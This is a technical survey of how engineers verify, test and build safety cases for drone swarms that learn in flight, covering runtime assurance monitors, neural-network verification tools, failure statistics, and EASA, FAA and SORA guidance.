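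*Earth-Bound* (Nelson, 2026) describes a cascading failure, but in Skymagic's account the drones reacted to a shared cause, with no mention of one drone's landing triggering the next. Engineers can address a cascade with more spacing, but a shared cause calls for a backup that doesn't depend on the same radio signals.

The fallback at Vivid Sydney's drone show worked in part. The pilots stopped the show, held the other drones in place and brought the unaffected ones back, according to Boing Boing's *Vivid Sydney’s drone show became a drone rainstorm*. Skymagic said no drone fell outside the safety boundary, as Lam reports in *Dozens of drones crash into Sydney harbour after light show glitch*. But a worker 20 m away heard drones smash onto the marina, according to the British broadcaster LBC, so some landings may have been hard.

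The landings were acceptable because the organisers had planned for drones to come down inside that boundary. A rescue swarm searches where people may be lying on the ground, and it can't clear the area first. Mejias and Roberts (2026) argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* that autonomous aircraft have to find a safe landing place themselves, using incomplete information and possibly with a fault. A backup controller that does this is far more complex than one that simply descends, so it is harder to verify.

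An earlier failure, in Melbourne in July 2023, shows what happens when the monitor does not trigger. Shortly after launch, the wind exceeded the drones' limit of 8 m/s, and at times it reached twice that. The pilot put the fleet into a hold, according to DroneXL (2025), but drones cannot hold their position in wind stronger than they can fly against, and 427 of the 500 fell into the harbour. The ground station had been displaying the wind speed all along, but the ATSB found that the pilot did not know this (*Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting*).

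### The F3269 standard

ASTM, an international standards organisation, approved an edition of F3269 in July 2021 to replace the 2017 edition. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active, and it appears to be the latest. The standard covers drones of all sizes and has an appendix on a drone whose flight control adapts through a neural network.

The standard describes four trusted components. An input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor detects misbehaviour, a switch selects the source of the commands, and one or more recovery functions act as backups. The designer defines the bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a tighter threshold at which the monitor triggers. The designer must also account for every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and must prevent harmful jolts when control switches. The standard gives no numbers for any of these, so the designer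 must do the hard calculations.

One requirement directly relevant to Sydney is that a recovery function must use only trusted data and be available when the monitor selects it. If a drone loses its position fix, a hold that needs that fix is not available, and the monitor has to choose another backup. When several are available, the standard requires a priority scheme, which might select the one with the least risky outcome.

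The standard limits its protection to what it calls coverage:

coverage = (states where some backup is known to work) ∩ (states where the monitor is known to detect trouble)

The designer must calculate both sets before the flight and ensure that the system operates only where they overlap. Neither set depends on what the controller has learned, so this approach suits a learning controller, but it is less suited to a swarm. The standard was written with a single runtime assurance system in mind and allows several if they don't compete to output the same data. Thirty drones meet this condition because each controls its own motors, but one drone's braking can still leave its neighbour with no safe command. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the research institute TII in Abu Dhabi, likewise warns that the conventional approach may fail to protect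 devices that work together. Each pair of the three searchers in a line is inside the set where its backups work, but the three together are outside it, so a designer who calculates coverage one pair at a time would miss the problem.

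## Verifying and testing a controller that keeps changing

Before a flight, the designer of a backup system has to know which states each backup can recover from, and the designer of a safety filter has to know that its barrier function is valid. Engineers establish this by formal verification, which proves a property of every possible flight, or by testing some flights and estimating the rest. Both kinds of evidence go out of date as the controller learns.

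### What a verifier calculates

In reachability analysis, a verifier starts from a set of states, such as every position within 0.4 m of a point, and computes a set containing every command the neural network could give in those states. It then applies the equations of motion to both sets to get a set containing every state the drone could reach one step later, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the resulting sets contains an unsafe state, no flight that begins in the starting set will reach one.

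The sets are usually larger than the exact ones, which are too complicated to compute. Many verifiers, for example, enclose each neuron's curved activation function between two straight lines, and the gap between the lines makes the set grow. An oversized set may include unsafe states that no real flight would reach, which makes the result inconclusive.

A verifier that stores only the range of each quantity can greatly overestimate how far a drone strays from its reference. An example is the altitude controller with gains of 6 and 4 from the section on tracking bounds, with a perfect model and steps of 0.1 s. The position error e (in m) and the speed error ė (in m/s) both start between −0.4 and 0.4. The next speed error is ė + 0.1·(−6e − 4ė) = 0.6ė − 0.6e, which lies between −0.48 and 0.48. The verifier instead adds 0.1 times the command, which lies between −4 and 4, to the current speed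 error and gets a range of −0.8 to 0.8. This calculation ignores the fact that the drone brakes when it moves fast. After 5 s of such steps, the computed range includes position errors of 150,000 km, although the real drone would have settled to within a millimetre of its reference.

Modern tools avoid much of this by tracking how the quantities depend on one another. Many also use branch and bound, which splits an inconclusive problem into smaller ones and tries each separately. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe this year's comparison of four tools on shared test problems. These are some results for one of them, CORA:

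| System | States | Hidden layers | Flight or run covered | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigating robot, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 neurons | 6 s | 2.3 s |
| Navigating robot, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 neurons | 6 s | 412 s |
| Car-like robot | 4 | 1 of 500 neurons | 10 s | 8.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 neurons | 5 s | 33.4 s |
| Docking spacecraft | 4 | 2 of 256 neurons | 40 s | No result after 95 s |

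The quadrotor proof assumes the drone starts level in still air, and it covers only the drone's height. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), tests six tools, including CORA, on a version of these problems in which the state advances in fixed steps. None of the six verified the quadrotor. CORA verified the car-like robot in 13 s, while the slowest successful tool took 4.5 hours. The quadrotor problem in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) is even smaller, with 6 states, two layers of 32 neurons and 1 s of flight.

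A network's training affects how hard it is to verify as much as its size does. The two navigating robots have networks of the same size, but the robustly trained one was 180 times faster to verify. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), CORA could verify that a gliding drone would be close enough to its target trajectory after 20 s only if its network had been trained on deliberately difficult inputs (adversarial training). Learning in flight seldom includes such training, so a few updates could make an easily verified controller slow to verify.

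Swarms are harder to verify than single drones. Splitting the range of each state variable in half divides the state space into 4,096 pieces for one quadrotor, 17 million for two and about 10¹⁰⁸ for thirty. In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), a verifier handled two simple robots in under a second, but with three it reached its 60 s limit without an answer. Engineers could verify each drone by itself and compare the tubes if the drones did not affect one another's motion, but downwash and safety filters both cause them to.

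### After each update

Verifying the controller again after every update can take too long. Pan and colleagues' drone changes its policy every 5 s, or 300 times in a 25-minute search. At 33.4 s each, checking these policies would take 2.8 hours per drone, and each proof would cover only 5 s of flight. The drone could instead keep flying its last verified policy while a computer checks the next one, and switch only if the check succeeds. It could then update about 44 times per search, which is fast enough to adapt to a new payload but not to a gust. The learned model of the drone also changes, so the equations must include its error as a disturbance, which widens the tube at every step.

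A second option is to complete the proof before take-off. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling, 2025) computes the largest connected region of network weights it can find in which every point provably meets a specification. It then projects the weights back into that region after any update, whatever data or algorithm produced the update. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does the same for policies trained by reinforcement learning. The approach suits drones because projection in flight should take far less computing than a new proof.

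However, the region may be too small to be useful. *SafeAdapt* warns that simple interval bounds loosen with network depth. As a rough example, suppose a network has 12 inputs, layers of 64 neurons and activities between −1 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 5. If learning may move every weight by 0.01, a neuron in the first layer can change by up to 0.12. In the second layer the limit is 64·0.01 + 5·0.12 = 1.24, and in the third it is 6.84. No activity can change by more than 2, so the third limit gives no information. A controller that adapts only the last layer, as Neural-Fly does, avoids this growth because its output is linear in the weights that change.

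The guarantee also covers only the task for which the engineer certified the region. If the engineer certified it for flight in calm air, a policy that adapts to a storm remains provably safe in calm air but has no such guarantee in the storm.

Another option is to verify the safety filter's barrier function and let the controller change freely behind it. Large swarms may need a learned barrier, which itself requires verification. *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zhang, Li et al., AAAI 2025) uses verification to improve such a barrier. The program Marabou searches for inputs that break the barrier's rules, which require its value to be non-negative in starting and safe states and negative in dangerous ones. The team labels each counterexample correctly and retrains the network on it.

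After one round of this, simulated drones spent 95.4% of their time outside the danger zone, and after five rounds they spent 99.5%. When the team retrained on randomly sampled violations instead, the figure rose only from 94.7% after the first round to 96.2% after the fifth. The team trained on 8 drones and tested on 4 to 1,024.

The proof behind these numbers is weaker than the title suggests. Checking the original network with Marabou is impractical, so the method trains and checks a small copy with layers of 64 and 32 neurons. On 100 random states, the copy and the original agreed on violations with an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper acknowledges that the copy may weaken the guarantee. The three rules also omit the limit on how fast the barrier value may fall, which keeps a drone in the safe set. Training encourages the network to respect this limit, but nothing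 verifies that it does. The results are therefore stronger evidence that verifiers find useful training examples than that the resulting swarm is safe.

*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) reduces the work of verification by checking a learned barrier during operation, over only the states the system could reach in the near future. If the check fails, a backup takes over before the system leaves the certified region. The check needs no access to the controller, so it still works after a learning update. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the barrier around a new obstacle and keeps the rest. If that fails, the method adjusts the controller as well, and then retrains locally. Local repair would help less after a learning update, because changing a network's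 weights usually changes its output almost everywhere.

### Proofs for any number of drones

Some swarm properties, such as the rule that two drones never search the same cell, do not depend on the details of flight. Engineers can verify these by model checking, in which they describe each drone as a machine with a few states, such as searching, returning and landing, and a program explores every combination. With five states per drone, thirty drones have about 10²¹ combinations, though the rules of the system exclude many of them. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), an ordinary model checker had not finished building its model of 90 robots after an hour.

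Parameterised verification proves a property for every possible number of agents. Checking a small group is enough when adding robots cannot make anything possible that the small group could not already do, because any violation in a large swarm then also appears in the small one. In one case, a check of two robots took less than 0.1 s and established the property for any number. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) addresses questions such as whether two agents can ever be in a restricted area together when the number of agents is unknown.

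Physical separation does not behave this way. In the earlier example of three searchers in a line, every pair could recover but the middle drone had no safe command, so a proof that considered only two drones would have missed the conflict.

*Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (2017) shows that when the number of locations on the ring is not fixed, a program can decide whether the robots always avoid bad configurations if they act in synchronised rounds, but no program can decide in every case whether they can reach a desired one. The robots are oblivious, meaning they remember nothing from earlier rounds, so they cannot learn.

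Other abstractions describe a group's geometry without tracking individual drones. *Swarm-STL* (Cheng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) encloses a group of drones in an ellipsoid and plans the ellipsoid's path. In three dimensions this takes 12 numbers per group, compared with 180 for the positions and velocities of thirty drones. The method does not verify learned controllers. Its theorem also assumes that drones within a group stay apart, which the individual drones' controllers must ensure.

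Abstract models usually leave out wind, limited thrust and late messages, and they can also miss partial failures. According to *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Winfield and Nembrini found that a robot that worked except for its wheels held its whole swarm in place, and was a bigger problem than one that had failed completely. A drone that has learned something wrong is likely to be a similar partial failure, since it still flies and sends messages.

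Parameterised proofs typically assume that every agent is a copy of one of a few templates, but thirty drones that learn separately soon follow thirty different policies. An engineer can cover them all with a template that may take any action its contract allows, such as moving to any cell that no other drone has reserved. If a filter enforces the contract, the proof holds for whatever policy each drone learns. But the template can hover forever, so the engineer cannot use it to prove that the swarm ever finishes its search.

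### How much a clean record proves

Testing needs no model of the drone, but it does need time. If failures occur at random at a rate of p per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−pT). That chance drops to 5% when pT reaches 3.0. After T hours without a failure, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below

p ≈ 3/T

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure. That is 34 years of non-stop flight for one drone, or 720,000 searches of 25 minutes. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

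Test hours count as evidence only if the test conditions resemble those of real missions. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) bases its estimates on an operational profile, which describes how often the system will meet each kind of input. Rescue teams often fly in bad weather, so a year of tests on calm days is a poor measure of their risk.

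Flying thirty drones at once cuts testing time by a factor of thirty only for faults that arise independently in each drone, such as a worn motor bearing. For these faults, ten failure-free flights of thirty drones count as 300 tests, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1%. A gust front or a flaw in the shared learning rule affects the whole swarm together, so for those causes the same flights count as only ten tests and rule out only rates above 26%. Tests of smaller swarms cannot replace these flights, because thirty drones form 435 pairs that could collide, while ten form only 45.

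Each learning update then weakens the evidence from earlier flight hours. Flying for 5 s without a failure shows only that the new policy's failure rate is below 2,160 per hour. The earlier hours still provide some evidence if the new policy is similar to the old one, but the engineer needs a limit on how much worse each update can make it. If each update can raise the failure rate by at most 1%, the rate could be 20 times higher after 300 updates, so a proven rate of 1 in 100,000 at take-off could become 1 in 5,000 at landing. Nobody has established a limit as tight as 1%.

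Engineers can avoid this problem by counting whole flights that start from the same weights, as with the limits on model error. The drones then have to reset their weights after each mission and lose what they have learned.

### Simulated hours and the search for failures

Bychkov gives a speed of up to 1,000 times real time for the swarm's digital twin, a simulation that follows the real swarm. At that speed, one computer could simulate 300,000 hours in 12.5 days, but it could run only about 13 complete searches in the 20 s between strategy updates. If all 13 succeeded, the engineer could rule out only failure rates above about 21%. The twin can therefore reject a bad strategy, but it cannot certify a good one to the standard a safety case would need.

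Simulated flights can also yield statistical versions of reachability analysis. *PCA-DDReach* (2025) computes a tube that contains a hovering quadcopter's next 5 s of flight with 99.99% confidence. A 25-minute search has 300 such periods, so the chance that one drone ever leaves its tube could be as high as 3%. For thirty drones, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 90%. Leaving the tube is not necessarily dangerous, but the confidence applies only to flights that resemble the simulated ones.

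Simulation is more useful for falsification, the deliberate search for failures. The search could vary the time, strength and direction of gusts while the simulated drones keep learning. After each run it would record the smallest distance between any two drones, then try gusts that reduce this distance. A run in which two drones come within 1 m of each other reveals a flaw in the learning rule, and an engineer can study that run step by step.

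Falsification often takes little computing time. CORA simulates random runs before it attempts a proof, and it needed less than 7 s to find and confirm a violation in the competition's airplane problem. But a search can miss violations, and its results do not give a failure rate because it deliberately picks difficult cases. Dong and colleagues therefore separate testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates reliability.

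### From the simulator to the field

Few researchers check whether swarms that are safe in simulation are also safe outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and 1% flew more than three drones. The "outdoor" test by Zhang and colleagues was a simulation, in which ten drones completed all 20 trials without a collision. Even if the simulator were perfect, 20 trials without a collision would only rule out collision rates above 14% per trial, at 95% confidence.

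Phillips and colleagues flew eight quadrotors outdoors. Twice a second, each drone computed a box containing the positions and velocities it could reach in the next 4 s and broadcast it by radio. If a drone's box overlapped a neighbour's, the drone braked and hovered. The calculation extrapolates the drone's current motion and requires no knowledge of the controller, so the method also suits drones that learn. However, a drone that accelerates suddenly can leave its box before the next check.

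They had tuned the system in a simulator that ran the same software but delivered every message instantly. In the field, several assumptions failed:

| | Design or simulation | Outdoor flights |
|---|---|---|
| Messages lost | None | About 40% |
| Message delay | None | 0.3 to 0.6 s on average, 2.8 s at worst |
| Time to compute a box | 5 ms | Up to 16 ms, then 5.3 ms after a fix |

In testing, the ground station sent all the drones to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 s ahead. These results would rule out a miss rate above about 2% if the tests were independent, but the flights came from only six deployments. If radio conditions on the day decide the outcome, there were effectively six tests, which rule out only miss rates above 39%.

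Their rule for coping with lost messages also needs correcting. At 40% loss, the chance of losing five messages in a row is 1%, so they try to fit five into the time before a collision by setting the interval between messages to (T + τ)/4, where T is the 4 s lookahead and τ is the radio delay. The delay uses up part of the lookahead, so the formula should be (T − τ)/4. Their interval of 0.5 s is short enough for a typical delay of 0.5 s, which allows up to 0.88 s between messages, but too long for the worst delay of 2.8 s, which allows only about 0.3 s. Even the corrected formula lets the fifth message arrive at the moment of impact. The 1% also assumes that losses are independent, but interference like the kind Skymagic blamed in Sydney could block all five messages.

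Learning drones show a similar gap between simulation and flight. The Neural Barriers filter with its approximate interval had no violations in simulation, but in real wind it let a drone that learned online enter the safety margin, even at a higher confidence level.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) combines formal models, simulation and real robots so that engineers can compare the results. If the results differ, at least one of the three contains a wrong assumption. Phillips and colleagues' simulator, for example, contained one about the radio. For a swarm that learns, engineers would need to make this comparison for the learning rule as well as for the initial controllers.

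## Building the safety case, and what regulators accept

Filters, error limits, clamps, backups and tests each support part of the claim that a swarm is safe. A safety case joins them into one argument about a particular swarm doing a particular job. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top and narrower claims below it, until a proof or a test report can support each claim directly.

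Regulators have accepted safety cases for new kinds of aviation that lacked settled rules, such as drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, according to *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2019).

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates use the Claims, Argument, Evidence notation. A claim asserts a property of the system, evidence is factual material, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, expresses similar trees with different symbols.

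Only a few kinds of step may lead from one claim to the next, and each needs a side claim that justifies it. An engineer can make the top claim, "the search swarm is safe", precise by restating it as "no two drones come within 1 m of each other". The next step might replace a claim about the learned controller with one about the safety filter. Its side claim is that every command passes through the filter on its way to the motors, which an engineer can check in the code. A further step might split the swarm into 435 pairs and show that each pair is safe. Its side claim, that safe pairs make a safe swarm, is false, because each pair of the three searchers in a line could recover while the middle drone had no safe command.

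A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. The three searchers, for example, are a rebutting defeater for "safe pairs make a safe swarm". An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim. If an engineer learns that every simulation behind a claim delivered radio messages instantly, the simulations are no longer good evidence for the claim, though it may still be true. Bloomfield and colleagues draw defeaters in the diagram itself and keep them there until new evidence resolves them.

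Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, searched 20 years of literature and found only ten public papers that included defeaters, with six safety arguments between them. They sorted the defeaters into seven categories. One of their examples concerns a claim that a small drone has enough power for an 8-minute flight, based on its battery use in two 1-minute flights. Extrapolating from short tests would also be a mistake for a learning swarm, because its controller may have changed by minute 20, so good behavior in minute 1 is weak evidence of how it will behave then.

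### Guidance for systems that learn

The best-known guidance for machine learning is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage the engineer fills in a ready-made argument pattern, and the six completed patterns form the safety case for one learned component.

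Much of the work is translating requirements for the whole system into requirements for its neural network. In one example, a car 50 m from a crossing must identify the pedestrians on it in their correct positions. For the neural network, this means that no box it draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

Hawkins and colleagues focus on supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) before deployment. Their method, AMLAS, would suit the search swarm's person detector, or a downwash network that engineers train before take-off and then leave unchanged. It does not suit the residual network of Pan and colleagues, which the drone refits every 3 seconds, because the data, training and verification stages would have to run 500 times in each search, on data that nobody had inspected. An engineer could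 still use AMLAS for the network's starting weights and treat every later change as a hazard to control in another part of the safety case.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, using a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without a collision. The adapted method helps with policies like those in many drone controllers. But the trial and error can finish before take-off, so guidance on reinforcement learning doesn't automatically cover learning in flight.

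Neither method deals with behaviour that arises only when many robots interact. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, adapted the six stages of AMLAS for this purpose. Their example is a swarm of robots that stores and returns jackets in a public cloakroom, at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. They start from hazards of the whole swarm, such as robots blocking an important route, and trace how one robot's fault can spread through its neighbours to cause them. They then write requirements for normal operation, for operation with faults and for the worst case:

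| Subject | Example requirement for the cloakroom |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one above 0.5 m/s in a day without faults |
| Radio faults | Collisions rise by less than 0.1% when 10% of the robots lose all communication |
| Stationary robots | Fewer than 10% at any time outside the delivery site |
| Nearby guests | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 m of a guest |
| Supervision | One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |
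| Locating people | People carry devices that tell the robots where they are |

Concrete numbers like these make a safety case testable, though some would be very hard to test. If the swarm has less than one serious collision a day, a rise of 0.1% is less than one extra collision in 1,000 days. Even with no collisions, an engineer would need about 3,000 days of operation to show with 95% confidence that the rise was that small.

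Some of the requirements would also have to change for a rescue. Thirty drones would need at least two supervisors. The radio requirement would have to allow for every drone losing messages, since Phillips and colleagues lost about 40% of theirs outdoors. A missing person cannot be expected to carry a device that tells the swarm where to look. The requirement for that device is also the only one in the collision, movement and environment groups that Abeywickrama and colleagues did not check in simulation.

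They suggest using other methods, such as AMLAS, to handle the adaptation of individual robots. But AMLAS concentrates on learning before deployment, so an engineer who uses both still has no guidance for thirty drones that learn in flight.

### Cases that change with the system

The Adelard templates include one for systems that change after deployment. Its top claim, that the system will stay safe, is supported by claims that the agreed changes are right, that engineers make and deploy them correctly, and that the organisation has procedures to manage change. The evidence includes impact assessments, repeated tests and signed approvals. Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend releasing an update to a few vehicles first and checking that vehicles running different versions can operate together safely.

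This works only if people have time to review each change. If all thirty drones replaced their policies every 5 seconds, as Pan and colleagues' drone does, one search would produce 9,000 policies. Nobody could review that many, and after the first update the swarm could contain thirty different versions.

Bloomfield and colleagues list this problem as a defeater, noting that changes may come too often for the procedures to capture. They propose runtime assurance, which runs the learning component under a monitor that continually checks its performance, and limits on learning, which define in advance the region in which its parameters may move. The template only names these remedies in a single table row, so the engineer has to supply the argument that they are enough.

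A dynamic assurance case updates its own evidence during operation. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, warn that online learning can invalidate a case that a regulator has already accepted. They would revise the written argument only between missions, because its purpose is to convince people. During a mission, a computer would track the probability that the system still has some safety-related property, and intervene if that probability fell too low.

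Their example is a drone that taxis along a runway using a camera. A neural network estimates its distance from the centreline, and a statistical model calculates the probability that the true distance is below 2 m. The network does not learn in operation, and they leave live updating of the safety case to later work.

The example also shows how such a number can mislead. The model divides the drone's possible positions into nine ranges, seven of which lie within 2 m of the centreline. When the inputs differ from the data used to build the model, it spreads the probability evenly over all nine. Asaadi and colleagues count this as an advantage because the even spread reflects the model's uncertainty. But seven ninths is 78%, so the model would report 78% confidence that the drone is near the centreline even when it has no useful information about the drone's position. An engineer would have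 to set the alarm threshold well above that.

In the search swarm, the number could be the probability that all 435 pairs stay at least 1 m apart for the next minute. If it fell, the drones could stop learning, spread out or return home. But the statistical model would be based on flights before the mission, so learning could make it out of date, like the other evidence.

### A safety case for thirty drones

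Suppose an authority wants the chance of a serious event to be at most 1 in 1,000 per search. (The figure is invented.) The top claim might read:

In a 25-minute search by thirty drones, over the stated area and in winds up to the stated limit, the probability that two drones come within 1 m of each other or that a drone seriously injures someone on the ground is at most 0.001.

The case for separation starts with the filter, which works as long as the drone's model is accurate enough and an allowed command exists. The other parts have to keep those conditions true or deal with their failure. Each has an assumption that a reviewer should attack first:

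| Sub-claim | Support | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The drones' commands keep every pair at least 1 m apart | Safety filter and separation budget | A drone with several neighbours always has an allowed command |
| Each drone's model is wrong by at most 1 m/s² | Error interval, updated in flight | The next errors resemble recent ones, even when a gust arrives |
| Learning cannot change behaviour faster than the interval can follow | Limit on weight updates | Engineers know how much a change in weights changes behaviour |
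| A drone whose filter or interval fails recovers in time | Verified backup controller | Whatever caused the failure has left the backup working |
| These claims hold in real rescue conditions | Outdoor flights, simulation and deliberate searches for failures | The test flights resemble the missions |
| A drone that comes down does not seriously injure anyone | Flight boundary and controlled descent | Few people are below, or the drone can detect and avoid them |

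Multiplying the failure probabilities of these parts would be wrong, because one event can make several of them fail. A gust front raises the model error on many drones, makes them all learn faster and may switch them to their backups at the same time. Without evidence of independence, the engineer has to add the probabilities of the sub-claims failing, and the total must stay within the allowance of 0.001.

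Suppose the error interval gets a quarter of it, or 1 in 4,000. The flight-level method described earlier, which records the largest model error anywhere in the swarm on each flight, would need 3,999 flights, or 69 days of continuous flying. The engineer could reasonably argue instead that an interval miss matters only when two drones are close. But gusts both cause misses and push drones together, so the safety case would need evidence of how often misses happen while drones are close.

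Changing the design to remove a weak assumption can take less work than collecting evidence for it. For the filter, the engineer could give each drone its own corridor, at least 1 m from any other. Each drone's filter then deals only with fixed walls, and unless the corridor is very narrow, a drone that can stop before one wall isn't forced into the other. The side claim also becomes true, because drones that stay in their corridors are always at least 1 m apart. The swarm would be less flexible, because a drone could not cross to help a neighbour until the planner had cleared a new corridor.

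Instead of limiting weight updates, the engineer can more simply clip the learned correction to at most 1 m/s². However much the weights change, the model error then cannot exceed the true residual by more than 1 m/s², and no Lipschitz constant is needed. If the true residual is itself at most 1 m/s², the error is at most 2 m/s². For two drones that close at 4 m/s and can each brake at 3 m/s², the separation budget rises from 3.4 m to 5.4 m. This works for a controller that adds a learned correction to a fixed model. An end-to-end learned policy has no separate correction to clip, although the filter behind it can still use a clipped model.

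### Why a limit on lost reward cannot support the collision claim

An engineer might hope to use a limit on suboptimality here, by giving the swarm a large penalty for each collision. Let G be the expected reward for ground searched, K the expected number of collisions and c the penalty for each one. The expected total reward is J = G − cK. If the best policy searches as much ground as possible without a collision, its reward is the largest possible G, and

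J* − J = (G_max − G) + cK

Suppose a theorem limits this loss to L. Since G cannot exceed G_max, K ≤ L/c, which looks like a limit on collisions that the engineer can tighten by raising c.

But L also depends on the penalty. When Bychkov's limit is applied consistently, each of its terms is proportional to R, the largest reward or penalty in one step, so L = bR for some number b. One collision in a step incurs a penalty of c, so R is at least c, and the limit on K can never be lower than b, however large the penalty.

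With the published parameters, b is about 75 for thirty drones. With every improvement considered earlier and the correct horizon factor, b is still 0.76, so the theorem would allow an average of up to 0.76 collisions over the ten steps it covers. If each step is one 2-second coordination cycle, a search has 75 of these ten-step periods, and the bound would allow an average of up to 57 collisions per search.

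If the reward leaves out collisions, the theorem does not limit them. A large loss of reward does not mean danger either, since thirty drones that never take off lose all their reward without colliding. Gohar and colleagues would class the argument from reward to safety as drawing the wrong conclusion, a fallacy they illustrate with the claim that a drone will receive a signal in the air because it receives one on the ground.

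### What civil authorities accept in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published some of the most detailed guidance on machine learning. Its first guidance, in 2021, covered models that engineers freeze before approval and excluded online learning. The second issue of its Concept Paper, from 2024, covers supervised learning and, to a limited extent, unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data.

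In that issue, EASA also restricts how critical a learned component may be. Aviation engineers grade components from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or lower, and unsupervised learning only at level D. It also bars developers from lowering the level of parts inside a learned component. Developers would therefore do better to build a search swarm's filter and backup as conventional software outside that component.

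The 2024 issue applies to systems that assist people or work under their full oversight. One operator supervising thirty drones can hardly oversee everything they do when each drone corrects its commands many times a second. Such a swarm probably belongs in the next category, advanced automation, which that issue leaves for later.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its guidance, open for comments until 12 August, that adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning. Neither the announcement nor the overview that EASA gave Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September mentions learning in operation. The overview does call for configuration control (knowing exactly which version of a system is in use) and for ways to detect falling performance and changing data after deployment. A frozen model that developers update occasionally can meet these expectations. They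 would be much harder to meet for a swarm that retrains itself every few seconds, which EASA's guidance still excludes in practice.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, partly to carry out the European Union's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised learning. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the rulemaking group included the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing and Amazon. A second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply the specifications to each part of aviation, but EASA's September overview does not list it among the published documents. EASA's terms of reference for this work list drone manufacturers among those affected.

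The proposal may leave some room for trials. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, quotes EASA as wanting to encourage "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". This is not a promise to approve in-flight learning, but an applicant could propose it in such a setting.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance makes the most explicit distinction between learned systems, which stay fixed in service, and learning systems, which keep changing. Engineers can gather the evidence for a learned system before it enters service, much as they do for other software, but assurance for a learning system has to continue in operation. The roadmap does not provide a complete method for approving learning systems.

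Developers also need an industry standard to follow. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that existing standards, such as DO-178 for airborne software, are insufficient because they assume that developers derive a system from written requirements, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from data. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EASA described it in 2024 as still under way. Drafts have concentrated on models that developers train offline and then freeze, which leaves out learning in flight.

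Many drone operators need none of these approvals for their software. Instead they use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities. The operator rates the risk of meeting crewed aircraft and the risk to people on the ground, which depends on the drone's size and speed and on how many people are below. These two ratings determine how much safety evidence the operator must supply. SORA rates the operation, not the type of software, so it allows in-flight learning in principle, but riskier operations require stronger evidence that the drone is reliable.

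SORA is a poor fit for swarms. Its 2019 edition covers collisions with crewed aircraft but leaves collisions between drones to later editions, so an operator could satisfy its air-risk requirements without any evidence about the swarm's 435 pairs of drones. Collisions within the swarm would matter only indirectly, because drones that collide fall to the ground. This gap is common. TII's *A Zero-Trust Approach to Autonomic Swarm Security, Resilience, and Safety* describes several standards for single drones and names AERoS as a first effort to address swarm behaviour.

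An operator could support a SORA application with the runtime assurance standard ASTM F3269, which allows for a controller that adapts, but would have to add the missing safety argument for a drone flying with several neighbouring drones.

### Military rules

Armed forces approve their own aircraft, so they could in principle move faster. US military airworthiness criteria define airworthiness as a property of a particular configuration of an aircraft system. If the weights count as part of the configuration, each update creates an unapproved configuration. If the approved configuration is the learning rule and its limits, updates within those limits need no new approval, but the evidence must cover everything the rule could produce.

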